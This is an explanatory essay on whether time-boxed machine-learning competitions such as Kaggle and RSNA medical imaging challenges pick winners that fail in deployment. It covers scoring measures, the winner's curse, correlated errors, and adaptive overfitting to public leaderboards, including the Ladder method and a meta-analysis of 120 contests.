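# Do time-boxed competitions reward systems that fail in real deployment?

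## What a competition measures and what "fail in deployment" means

A machine-learning competition is a contest to build the best program for a single task, such as spotting fractures on scans or forecasting a shop's sales. Organisers publish a set of cases with the right answers for the programs to learn from, then rank contestants by how well their programs answer other cases that were kept back. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, define such a contest by its objective scoring function, its independent teams working in parallel and its time limit. Such contests are called time-boxed because of this limit, and whoever has the best score at the deadline wins.

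Many of these contests run on Kaggle, a website that Google bought in 2017. Critics such as the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner argue that winning programs are often of little use outside the contest, while Sculley and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Kaggle, think competitions set the standard for rigorous testing. To judge between these views, we need to know what a contest measures and what would count as a winner failing in deployment. Deployment here means routine use on the cases, people or attackers encountered outside the contest.

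### One contest from start to finish

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has run at least one AI contest a year since 2017. In July 2022 it opened one on detecting neck fractures in CT scans. *Performance of the Winning Algorithms of the RSNA 2022 Cervical Spine Fracture* (2024) is the organisers' account of it. Twelve institutions on six continents supplied 3,112 scans. The organisers released 2,019 of them for training, with labels showing which of the seven neck vertebrae were broken in each, and kept 1,093 for testing. They split the scans at random within groups of the same hospital, age, sex and fracture level, so that the training and test scans would resemble each other.

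Each entry, meaning a model submitted by a team, had to give eight probabilities for every scan, one for a fracture in each vertebra and one for a fracture anywhere in the neck. The organisers scored these with a weighted log loss, a penalty that grows steeply as a wrong answer gets more confident. If a vertebra is broken and the entry gives that a probability of 0.9, the unweighted penalty is about 0.1; at 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Calling a patient with a fracture healthy was weighted seven times as heavily as missing the fracture at a single vertebra. The final score was the average penalty over all predictions and scans, and the lowest won.

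The test scans were split into two parts. Scores on 304 of them determined the public leaderboard, which everyone could see during the contest. The other 789 formed the private test set, whose scores only the organisers could see until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* describes the usual Kaggle arrangement, in which contestants receive all the test cases shuffled together and without answers, so they should not know which part each case belongs to. The server scores every entry on both parts but shows only the public result. Some contests go further and keep the test cases on the server. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) describes RSNA's 2026 contest on knee scans, in which contestants submitted code that had to process the hidden scans offline within nine hours.

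Each public score reveals a little about the test cases, so a team with unlimited attempts could tune its entry to their quirks. Kaggle contests therefore limit attempts, often to five a day, according to *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents built from old Kaggle contests. In a 2025 contest on telling real texts from fakes, the European Space Agency allowed three attempts a day and let each team submit at most two entries for the final ranking. *Fake or Real* (2025), the description of that contest, gives overfitting to the public test set as the reason for these limits.

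At the deadline the platform stops taking entries and reveals the private scores, which decide the winner. The order can change a great deal. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, point out that someone who led the public leaderboard for a month could in theory finish last. The neck-fracture contest, for which RSNA put up $30,000 in prize money, had drawn 12,871 entries from 883 teams by the time it closed on October 27. The organisers named the eight best teams as winners, honoured them at the society's annual meeting and made their algorithms public. Prsizes and the number of competitors have grown since. RSNA offered $77,000 for the knee contest, including its first awards for efficient models, and Kooklan's entry stood 582nd in a field of 6,299.

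Medical imaging challenges outside Kaggle tend to differ from Kaggle competitions, though the two kinds overlap. They grew mainly out of a 2007 contest on outlining the liver, held at an academic conference. In the ISLES'22 challenge, on outlining stroke damage in brain scans, teams developed their algorithms on labelled scans, checked them on remote servers in a "sanity-check" phase, and then submitted them for a final test on undisclosed data. The organisers left the scans unprocessed to imitate clinical conditions. *DeepISLES* reports 476 registered participants, but only 20 teams reached the sanity check, 15 submitted to the final test, and 12 of those submissions met the rules. The final ranking therefore covered 12 algorithms, while a Kaggle ranking can cover thousands.

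In a red-teaming contest, participants act as attackers, trying to make an AI system break a stated rule, such as never disclosing a password. The organisers record the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that break the rule. The contest doesn't need a fixed set of test cases, because the attackers invent them as they go. When the entries are defences, their scores depend on who attacked them and how long the attackers had. Not every security-themed contest works this way. In *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), contestants looked for hidden triggers, but they submitted a file of candidates that Kaggle scored against a fixed set, a third of it public and the rest private.

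### The measures

Log loss is useful for ranking entries but doesn't give a doctor a good idea of what to expect. In *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets* (2024), Kitamura, Prevedello, Colak and other organisers of RSNA's contests explain that measures such as log loss pick up fine differences between entries, but that it is harder to infer clinical performance from them. A small invented example illustrates the measures that clinicians know better. An entry scores 100 emergency patients for a neck fracture, and 10 of them have one.

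| Score from the entry | Patients with a fracture | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 3 |
| Middle | 2 | 6 |
| Low | 2 | 81 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 10%. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a high or middle score. It then catches 8 of the 10 fractures, a sensitivity of 80%, and leaves 81 of the other 90 patients unflagged, a specificity of 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have a fracture, here 8 of 17, or 47%. If the hospital keeps the same program but raises the cut-off to flag only high scores, sensitivity falls to 60%, while specificity rises to 97% and the positive predictive value to 67%.

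The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a fracture has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The fracture patient scores higher in 684 of them and ties in 192, so the AUC is (684 + 96) / 900, or 0.87. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

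Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition, and specificity only on those who don't, so both can stay the same when the mix of patients changes, while the positive predictive value shifts with the mix. In the private test set of the neck-fracture contest, 46% of the scans showed a fracture. The eight winners reached an average AUC of 0.96 there, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94% at cut-offs that the organisers chose afterwards. At those averages, about 93% of flagged scans in the test set would have a fracture. At the hospital in the table, where one patient in ten has a fracture, the figure would drop to about 62%, even if the programs read every kind of scan as well as before.

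### Three senses of "fail"

Suppose a contest's winning entry has a sensitivity of 92% and the runner-up has 90%, both with the cut-off set for a specificity of 90%. Three hospitals then test both programs at that specificity, and each hospital will only use a program that meets its own minimum sensitivity.

| Hospital | Winner's sensitivity | Runner-up's sensitivity | Hospital's minimum | How the winner fails |
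|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 86% | 83% | 80% | Score drop |
| East | 92% | 95% | 80% | Rank change |
| South | 92% | 90% | 97% | Unfit for use |

At North, the winner does worse than it did in the contest. This is a score drop, and it matters little to the hospital because the winner is still the better program and still clears the minimum. At East, the winner does exactly as well as it did in the contest, but the hospital would have caught more fractures with the runner-up. This is a rank change, and nobody who tested only the winner would notice it. At South, the contest score was accurate and the better program won, but it is still unfit for use because neither program meets the hospital's minimum.

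Each sense of "fail" needs different evidence. Measuring a score drop requires an external test, which runs the winner on data from a source that supplied none of the training data, and a comparison of the result with the contest score. Finding a rank change requires running several entries on the same outside data. Whether a system is unfit depends on a requirement that somebody has to state, and that requirement may differ greatly between a tool that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and one that reads scans on its own.

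A winning model that nobody uses may be a waste of good work, but it fits none of these categories and is not evidence that winners fail in deployment. Ian Pan, a radiologist in training who won RSNA's 2018 pneumonia contest, says in RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard* that he always wants to see how the solutions do in the real world, "but there are so many barriers to implementation." *Systematic review of artificial intelligence competitions in radiology* (2025), which covers 26 contests held between 2017 and 2023, found too little information to judge their clinical or commercial use.

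### The claim as an argument

The critics' case is easier to test when its steps are separate:

1. A time-boxed competition rewards the top score at the deadline.
2. A score can rise without any rise in the quality that deployment needs.
3. Contestants find such gains.
4. The rules do not catch those gains before the organisers award the prize.

Therefore, winners tend to fail in deployment.

Premise 1 describes the format. Premise 2 could be true for several unrelated reasons. An entry might get lucky with the test cases, use a clue in the data files that would be absent with real patients, or do well on a scoring rule that ignores something the hospital cares about. "Find" in premise 3 does not imply cheating, or even intention, because among 12,871 entries some score gains that don't carry over to deployment will arise by accident, and these raise an entry's rank as real gains do.

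Premise 4 mostly concerns the private test set. Its cases differ from those behind the public leaderboard, so it can expose an entry that a team has tuned to that leaderboard. It is much less clear how the private set could expose a weakness shared by the training data and both parts of the test data, and the organisers of the neck-fracture contest had taken care to make all three alike.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on how large the empty gains are. If they are small compared with the real ones, the winner may still be the best entry available and good enough for the job. The argument also leaves out one cause of failure, since a program with no empty gains can still lose accuracy in a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the contest. It must also use "fail" in the same sense throughout, because evidence that scores drop does not show that winners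 are unfit for use.

### What organisers say contests are for

One objection questions whether the conclusion matters, without disputing the premises. On this view, winning entries were never meant for direct use, so the contest is not at fault if they fail in deployment.

In an August 2026 RSNA article, the radiologist Errol Colak, who has helped run several of RSNA's contests, describes their lasting benefits as large annotated datasets that remain available to researchers and winning code that others can study and build on. Felipe Kitamura, whose team came third in the 2017 contest on estimating children's bone age, says the visibility it brought got him a job leading an AI team. The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues lists five goals, none of which is a product ready for the clinic: better solutions to the task, a head-to-head comparison of methods on the same data, public datasets,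 bringing radiology's problems to data scientists, and a chance for doctors and data scientists to learn. Clinical testing is a "next step" for the winning models, and clinical use would also need regulatory approval.

The same authors call education the main goal and conclude that the private test set should be as similar as possible to the training data, because a contest should be fair to its contestants and this similarity keeps chance out of the result. They acknowledge that such a contest does not select the models that carry over best to other institutions, which bears directly on premise 4. For a research model, they would instead want a test set that matches clinical truth closely enough to predict performance in practice. They also say that organisers generally choose tasks they already expect AI to manage, and that a strict timetable limits how complicated a contest can get.

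RSNA's publicity, by contrast, emphasises patient care. When the society launched the neck-fracture contest, Colak said that the resulting models "may help advance patient care", particularly in places with few expert neuroradiologists, and that they could move scans with fractures to the front of the queue in busy hospitals. RSNA's *AI Challenges*, the society's general page on the programme, presents each contest as a demonstration of how AI can improve patient care. A hospital manager who read this publicity would be unlikely to conclude that the winners are teaching material, although it doesn't promise that they are ready to install.

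The objection is also stronger against some senses of "fail" than others. A contest that exists to teach people and publish data has succeeded even if the winning model is unfit for use, and a score drop is expected when the test set was built to resemble the training data. A rank change is harder to excuse, because comparing methods is one of the organisers' own goals. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, which describes the data behind two contests on detecting the spread of breast cancer, gives a meaningful comparison of algorithms as the main goal of challenges in general. If the order of the entries holds only on the contest's own data, researchers who copy the winner's method may be copying the wrong one, even if nobody meant to use the winner in a hospital.

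## Luck at the top of the ranking

Oakden-Rayner's *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), prompted by a new contest on finding bleeding in brain CT scans, argues that the winners of such contests owe their place to luck. This is so even when the contest runs as intended, with a private test set that is new to everyone and only one try per entry. A trained program normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same scan, so the luck comes from which scans are in the test set. If they happen to include many bleeds between the brain and the skull, an entry that is especially good at finding those will outscore one that would do better on a hospital's usual mix.

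Oakden-Rayner illustrates the role of luck with a supposedly magic coin. Someone flips it ten times and takes eight or more heads as proof of magic, since a fair coin does that only about 5% of the time. If 100 people each run this test once on a fair coin, about five of them will find "magic", and the chance that at least one does is over 99%, even if nobody cheats. Skill gives only a limited advantage. If one person's coin is bent to land heads 60% of the time, it is better than the other 99 coins but still gets eight or more heads in only 17% of attempts.

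The post also examines a Kaggle contest on outlining pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung, on chest X-rays. Entries were ranked by Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the area an entry marks overlaps with the area experts marked. The first-place entry won $30,000 and the second won nothing, though their scores differed by 0.0014. According to a standard sample-size calculator, showing a difference that small would take 920,000 test cases, and the contest had about 3,200. Oakden-Rayner then accounted for about 500 tests by 351 teams with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. This raised the requirement to 2.6 million cases.

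By the same method, the pneumothorax winner was distinguishable only from the entries in 192nd place and below. In RSNA's pneumonia contest, which had 3,000 test images and 350 teams, the winner was distinguishable from the entries in 30th place and below. The pneumonia winner therefore still beat more than 300 teams by a margin that luck would not easily explain.

After the post spread more widely than expected, Oakden-Rayner added a disclaimer that its statistics are wrong, though "meant to be wrong in the right direction", and only illustrate the idea. Better statistics would need information that public leaderboards don't show. The idea contains two claims, that the winner's score is too high and that the winner may not be the best entry, and each needs its own calculation.

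### How far luck can lift the top score

Statisticians call the inflation of the top score the winner's curse. Suppose that N entries are equally good, and that each one's score is its true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that a given entry's noise exceeds some height x is at most e^(−x²/2σ²). Among N entries, then, we should expect at most N × e^(−x²/2σ²) to land above x. This number falls to one when

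x = σ√(2 ln N).

We expect less than one entry above that height, so the top score will rarely be much higher. On average, the top score exceeds the true quality by at most this value.

For example, if 1,000 entries each have a true accuracy of 90% and the test has 1,000 cases, the noise is σ = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. √(2 ln 1,000) is about 3.7, so the excess is at most 0.035. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, calculated an average top score of 0.9294 for this case, an excess of about 0.03. The organisers would announce a winner with about 93% accuracy, although every entry's true accuracy is 90%.

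Luck raises the top score only slightly more as entrants are added, because its effect grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. For a test of 3,000 cases, Møllersen and Holsbø found that going from 100 entries to 5,000 raises the average top score from 0.914 to 0.920. The size of the test matters much more. With 1,000 entries, luck adds 0.029 to the top score on a test of 1,000 cases and 0.010 on a test of 10,000.

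In medicine, a test set with many patients can still give imprecise scores if few of them have the disease. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated a test of 3,000 patients, 51 of whom had the disease, with independent entries whose true AUC was 0.90. The best measured AUC averaged 0.956, because with so few diseased patients an entry could score well above its true AUC by chance.

### Entries that make the same mistakes

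These calculations unrealistically assume that the entries' errors are independent. Contestants train on the same scans and often start from the same published networks, and their entries make errors on the same blurred images. When the test sample contains many hard cases, all the scores fall.

We can therefore split the noise in each score into a part that all the entries share and a part peculiar to each. The shared part moves the whole leaderboard up or down without changing the order, and it averages out to zero over many possible draws. Only the unshared part can lift one entry above its equals. If the errors of any two entries have a correlation of ρ, the unshared part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and the limit on the average excess becomes

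σ√(1 − ρ) × √(2 ln N).

At a correlation of 0.9, √(1 − ρ) is 0.32, so the excess in the example falls from about 0.03 to about 0.01.

A correlation of 0.9 probably fits entries that teams have copied from one another better than it fits independent work. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 programs on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 got the same 28% of images right, and all 66 failed on another 5%. At the programs' average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement on 85% of images corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. (Møllersen and Holsbø put it at 0.36, but the formula they give yields 0.59.) Mania and colleagues also looked at the 20 highest-scoring networks from a single automated search.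 One might expect these to be more alike, but their agreement also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. At that level, the excess in the example would be about 0.019.

Entries also differ in quality, which reduces the curse further, since a weak entry can't win however lucky it is. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation with 1,000 entries and 3,000 cases, the top score exceeded the best entry's true quality by 0.017 when entries were equally good and independent, and by 0.010 when they differed in quality and their errors had a correlation of 0.36. The winner's own drop would be somewhat larger, because the winner is not always the best entry.

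Oakden-Rayner also made the charge of luck against ImageNet, asking whether anyone believed that its mid-2010s progress was more than "crowdsourced overfitting". Mania and colleagues recount that Recht and others built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark by following the original procedures. The programs scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, so their ranking did not rest mostly on luck.

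### Comparing two entries on the same cases

Shared errors also cast doubt on the figure of 920,000 cases. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives that figure if both scores are near 0.87 and each entry is tested on a separate group of patients. In a contest, both entries are tested on the same patients. A paired comparison uses only the cases that one entry gets right and the other gets wrong, because the others don't show which entry is better.

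In an invented test of 1,000 cases, entry A gets 900 right and entry B gets 880. If we treat these as results from separate groups, the gap of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4 points, and chance could easily produce it. But if the two entries differ on only 30 cases, of which A gets 25 right and B gets 5, the same scores come with strong evidence that A is better. If the entries were equally good, each would have an even chance of being right on each of those 30 cases, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 3,000 tries. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, especially emphasizes paired tests, but they need the results for each case, and leaderboards show only totals.

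The number of cases needed shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ. If we treat the Dice score as a percentage of right answers, the 920,000 cases become about 370,000 at a correlation of 0.6 and 92,000 at 0.9. Even 92,000 is far more than the roughly 3,200 cases in the contest, so Oakden-Rayner was right that the contest could not show that its winner was better than the runner-up.

A contest has to place someone first, however, and even without proof, the entry with the higher score is more likely to be the better one. With 3,200 cases and no prior reason to favour either entry, a lead of 0.0014 gives the leader about a 57% chance of being truly better than the runner-up if their errors are independent, and about 70% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Other contests leave less doubt about the winner. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021), in *Classifier uncertainty*, studied a Kaggle contest on classifying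 images of cells, with about 15,000 private test images. They estimated a 93% chance that the winner was truly better than every other entry, but the order from fourth place down was uncertain. They treated the scores as independent, so a paired calculation would probably have given the winner an even higher chance.

### Leads and noise in real contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, checked whether the winners of eight Kaggle medical contests led by more than noise. They defined the lead as the gap between the best entry and the one at the top-10% mark, and measured noise by how widely the change from public to private score varied across entries. In five of the contests, including one on bleeding in the brain, the subject that had prompted Oakden-Rayner's post, the noise was larger than the lead. In the pneumothorax contest, scores fell from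 the public to the private set by more than the lead, which they attributed to overfitting. (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little overfitting across more than 100 Kaggle contests.) Only the winners of the contests on COVID-19 abnormalities and on outlining nerves led by more than the noise.

Small tests explain part of this result. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* gives the test size as 120 for the schizophrenia contest and at most 1,000 for the lung cancer contest. The measure of noise also slightly understates how well the winners' leads stand out from chance, because it combines the noise of both test sets, while the prize depends only on the private set. If 30% of the test cases are public and 70% private, the difference between the two scores is about 1.8 times as noisy as the private score. On the other hand, the winner's lead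 is partly luck, so it overstates the winner's advantage.

In an essay for the OECD, Varoquaux and Cheplygina conclude that in most of these contests the top algorithms are "not practically better or worse than one another". That conclusion is too strong for the smallest tests, because the noise in 120 cases could mask a difference that matters to patients. In their 2022 paper, they warn that a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that there is no effect. They also note that a small change in the scoring formula can reorder a ranking, even without new noise.

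Møllersen and Holsbø estimated the winner's curse in three Kaggle contests, with very different results:

- In a contest on predicting obesity risk, with 13,840 test cases and 3,558 teams, the top accuracy was 0.9116 and their estimate of the best true accuracy was 0.9050. The excess is tiny, yet about a quarter of the entries scored above 0.9050.
- In a contest on diseases of cassava leaves, the winner scored 0.9132 and the runner-up 0.9043, on roughly 15,000 images. No other entry fell within the winner's margin of error, so luck is an unlikely explanation.
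- In a contest on melanoma, the winner's AUC was 0.949, and the estimate of the best true AUC was only 0.899. Fewer than 2% of the images showed a melanoma. The estimate assumes independent errors, so it overstates the drop, as Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge.

Luck affects the ranking most when the data contain little information about the answer. In the brain tumour contest that RSNA ran with MICCAI, a society for medical image computing, contestants had to predict a genetic feature of a tumour from MRI scans. If the scans hold little trace of that feature, the entries are close to Oakden-Rayner's coin flips. Suppose that 1,000 entries guess independently at random on 200 patients, half of whom have the feature. The best AUC will average about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a typical entry, and correlation between entries won't reduce the excess because their errors aren't correlated. Bönisch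 and Losaria found that public and private scores in the real contest were on "entirely different scales". A weak signal could contribute to that, but so could a different mix of patients in the public and private test sets, and their plots don't distinguish between these explanations.

Scores in RSNA's 2026 knee contest, which had 6,299 teams, were tightly clustered. Teams were ranked by their average AUC over 12 findings. The best private score was 0.960 and the tenth-best team had 0.957, while 1,297 teams had 0.942 and another 287 had 0.943. Much of the clustering came from copying. Some contestants had published ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, and at least three versions of these scored 0.942 on the private set. Kooklan added a small correction to one of them and got 0.943, while Kooklan's own best model scored 0.872 when entered alone. Kooklan's 582nd place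 therefore depended on a 0.001 lead over the 1,297 teams at 0.942 and on the order in which tied teams had submitted.

All of Kooklan's submissions scored 0.014 to 0.022 lower on the private set than on the public one, and the drop was about the same for Kooklan's own models as for the copied ensembles. This suggests a shift that entries share, and such shifts change everyone's score but hardly affect the ranking.

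The top teams' lead over the crowd is harder to attribute to luck. The winner was 0.018 ahead of the copied ensembles, six times the spread within the top ten. Eight of the top ten teams later published their methods, and seven of those had used a language model to get better labels by reading the training images as well as the radiologists' reports. No one has isolated how much this contributed, as Kooklan points out, but one would expect a real lead to have a common factor like this behind it. Luck could still have decided which of the ten came first.

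### What luck can cost

The same arithmetic limits how much quality a user loses by deploying the winner. If another entry is truly better but scored lower, the difference in luck must have been at least as large as the difference in quality. The better entry's luck averages zero, so the average loss can't exceed the winner's average luck, which the formula for the winner's curse already limits. In the example with 1,000 entries and 1,000 cases, a hospital that deployed the winner would give up, on average, at most 0.035 in accuracy if errors were independent and at most about 0.011 if their correlation were 0.9.

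Luck therefore mainly explains rank changes among nearly equal entries. Such changes are probably common, but they do a hospital little harm, because the entry it missed was hardly better. They matter more to researchers who copy the winner's method because, as Oakden-Rayner complains, nobody knows which of a hundred entries used a reliable method and which happened to suit the test cases. That is a fair objection to studying only the winner's code when chance could explain its lead over the next twenty entries.

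Luck also explains a drop in score. The drop is usually small, but it can be several points of AUC when the test contains few patients with the disease. Luck can make an unfit winner look fit for use only when the required performance lies between the winner's true performance and its score. If a winner scores 93% but its true accuracy is 90%, the score would mislead a hospital that requires 92%, but not one that requires 80%.

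The title of Oakden-Rayner's post is a stronger claim than this. Oakden-Rayner defines a useful model as one that works for the task it was trained on. If 1,000 equally good programs compete, the winner is as good as the others even if the ranking is pure chance, so luck in the ranking would not explain why that winner then missed most of the bleeds in a hospital's scans.

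## Overfitting to the public leaderboard

The luck described so far would affect a contest even if each team submitted once and nobody saw a score before the deadline. On Kaggle, contestants see a public score after every submission and use it to decide what to change next. Over several months, their entries can come to fit the particular cases used to calculate that score, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting.

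Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define it through a gap between two losses. Let S be the test set that keeps supplying scores, and D the whole population of cases from which the organisers drew S at random. If L_S(f) is the average loss of an entry f on S, and L_D(f) is its average loss over the population, the gap is

L_D(f) − L_S(f).

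If an entry gets 10% of the public cases wrong but would get 12% of the population wrong, the gap is 2 percentage points. Part of the gap may be luck. Adaptive overfitting is the part that arises because earlier scores on the public cases influenced the entry.

Distribution shift, a difference between the contest's data and the data met in deployment, is a separate matter. If a hospital's patients differ from the contest's population, the entry will have some other average loss there, L_H(f). The total change from the public leaderboard to the hospital is then

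L_H(f) − L_S(f) = [L_H(f) − L_D(f)] + [L_D(f) − L_S(f)].

The first bracket is the effect of the shift, and the second contains both luck and adaptive overfitting.

Private scores decide the winner, so adaptive overfitting to the public leaderboard can't win the prize by itself. But a team that trusts the public score may keep useless changes, reject good ones, or pick the wrong entries for the final ranking.

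### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboard that involves no machine learning at all. Suppose that the right answer to every test case is either 0 or 1. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Note the public score of each list.
3. Discard the lists that got fewer than half of the public cases right.
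4. For each case, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

With 4,000 public cases, the surviving lists are right on about 50.6% of them on average. A majority vote adds up their tiny advantages over chance. If the attacker starts with 1,000 lists, about 500 survive, and their majority answer is right on about 61% of the public cases. The attacker doesn't need to know which cases are public. On the private cases, the vote is still right only about half the time, because the scores contained no information about them.

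Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 cases, 4,000 of them public, with scores rounded to five decimal places as on Kaggle. The public score improved rapidly as submissions increased, while the score on the other 8,000 cases stayed at chance.

Luck alone would have raised the score much less, since the best of 1,000 lists gets only about 53% of the public cases right. For k submissions, the top score's gain from luck grows with √(ln k), whereas its gain from the attack grows with √k until that gain becomes large. A limit of five submissions a day only slows the attack, since an attacker could still submit 450 lists in 90 days and reach about 57.5%.

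Few contestants would do this on purpose, but ordinary tuning can resemble it. Someone who tries many small changes and combines those that raise the public score is also selecting on noise, and the effects add up.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, which they call the Ladder, is to withhold scores that reflect mostly noise. The organisers choose a step size, η, and the server treats each team's submissions as follows:

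1. Compute the new submission's loss on the public set.
2. Compare it with the team's best published loss.
3. If the new loss is lower by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Here is a short invented run with a step size of 0.01:

| Submission | Loss on the public set | Loss it must beat | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|
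| 1 | 0.304 | none | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.266 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the team that its second submission was 0.007 better than its first, which may be noise. With the Ladder, the team learns only that the second submission wasn't clearly better. Losses here lie between 0 and 1, so the published loss can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. This limits how many different sequences of feedback the team could receive, and therefore how many different entries could result. The proof of the error bound relies on this limit, because a public set of reasonable size can accurately measure only a limited number of entries at once.

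Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest difference, at any point in the contest, between the published loss and the lowest true loss among the submissions so far. With n public cases, k submissions and a suitable step size, the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" proves that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public cases. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack with random lists produces an error of the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 public cases, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the attack's gain from about 4 percentage points to about 31, but it raises the error bound for the Ladder, the paper's own method, by only 11%.

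The bound is loose, however. For 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the published loss is within about 0.22 of its true value, even with the best step size. It is more useful for showing how slowly the error grows than for estimating its size in a real contest.

A good step size is also hard to choose before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt give a second version of the Ladder. In this version, a submission must beat the old best by at least one standard error of the difference between them, measured on the same cases. They adapted the attack to this version, and the published score still stayed within the range that luck alone would produce. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, the only change in the private top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped. That contest had little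 overfitting to correct, so the replay is mainly evidence that the Ladder leaves a sound ranking almost unchanged.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why overfitting is often mild on leaderboards that don't use it. Contestants who act only on clear improvements over their previous best already follow much the same rule.

### Public and private scores in 120 contests

Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to find out how much overfitting happens in practice. They measured it as the difference between a submission's public and private scores, using the private score as an estimate of performance on the population. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that ranked entries by accuracy, which they analysed at three levels.

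"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" first plots the private accuracy of all submissions to 34 contests against their public accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy levelled off. In 33 of them, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was a contest on robot data, whose organisers confirmed that they had not split the test set purely at random.

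The top 10% of submissions by public accuracy are the most likely to have adapted to the public set. Among these submissions, public and private scores were still nearly equal in two of the four contests with the most submissions. In the third, on predicting insurance purchases, public accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher than private accuracy. In the fourth, on speech recognition, private accuracy was higher by about the same amount, which overfitting to the public set would not produce.

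At the third level, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gaps. For each submission, they calculated how often randomly splitting its right and wrong answers into public and private parts would produce a gap as large as the real one. In most of the four largest contests, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if tuning had some effect. But the insurance contest had almost 200,000 test cases, enough to make even a tiny gap distinguishable from chance. Some adaptive overfitting probably occurred in these contests, but it was small.

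In most of the 34 contests, the average gap over all submissions was between −2 and +2 percentage points, and negative about as often as positive. The largest contest, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public cases. An attack that submitted that many random lists could gain about 8 points on a task with two possible answers, but the real contestants gained almost nothing. The other 86 contests, scored by AUC, log loss and similar measures, had similar results, though Kaggle's data did not allow error bars for them.

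Five of the 34 accuracy contests had much larger gaps. One was the robot contest, and another had only 90 cases in its public set. A third had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, and recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the test set was effectively far smaller. The last two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because scores on small sets are noisy and partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

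Their result is therefore least reassuring for medicine, where contests often have a few hundred test cases. The public leaderboard of the neck-fracture contest used 304 scans, much closer to the test-set sizes of the outliers than to that of the insurance contest. Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. They can't tell from their data, because Kaggle limits how often teams may submit, and nobody knows how the same contests would have gone without limits.

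The study isolates overfitting by excluding distribution shift, since a random split makes the public and private cases alike. A small gap between the public and private scores is therefore no evidence that an entry would work at another hospital. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that shift is the more pressing problem, because several of the contests with substantial gaps had non-random splits.

### Small and heavily reused test sets

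*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of tuning on a small public set. It traces how individual decisions affected the public and private scores in a contest that ended in November 2026. Contestants measured muscle thickness and the length and angle of fascicles (bundles of muscle fibres) on ultrasound images. The public leaderboard used 103 images and the private one 206. Kooklan, whose entry in the knee contest appeared in the previous section, came 69th of 690 teams. The score was an average error, so lower was better, and it was simple enough to isolate the effect of a single change.

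Of the 65 changes that Kooklan examined, 45 moved the public and private scores in the same direction. Among the 29 changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction. Among the 21 that moved the public score by less than 0.003, only 12 did, which is hardly better than chance. One of the large changes, a correction for images with non-square pixels, improved the public score by 0.029 and the private score by 0.037.

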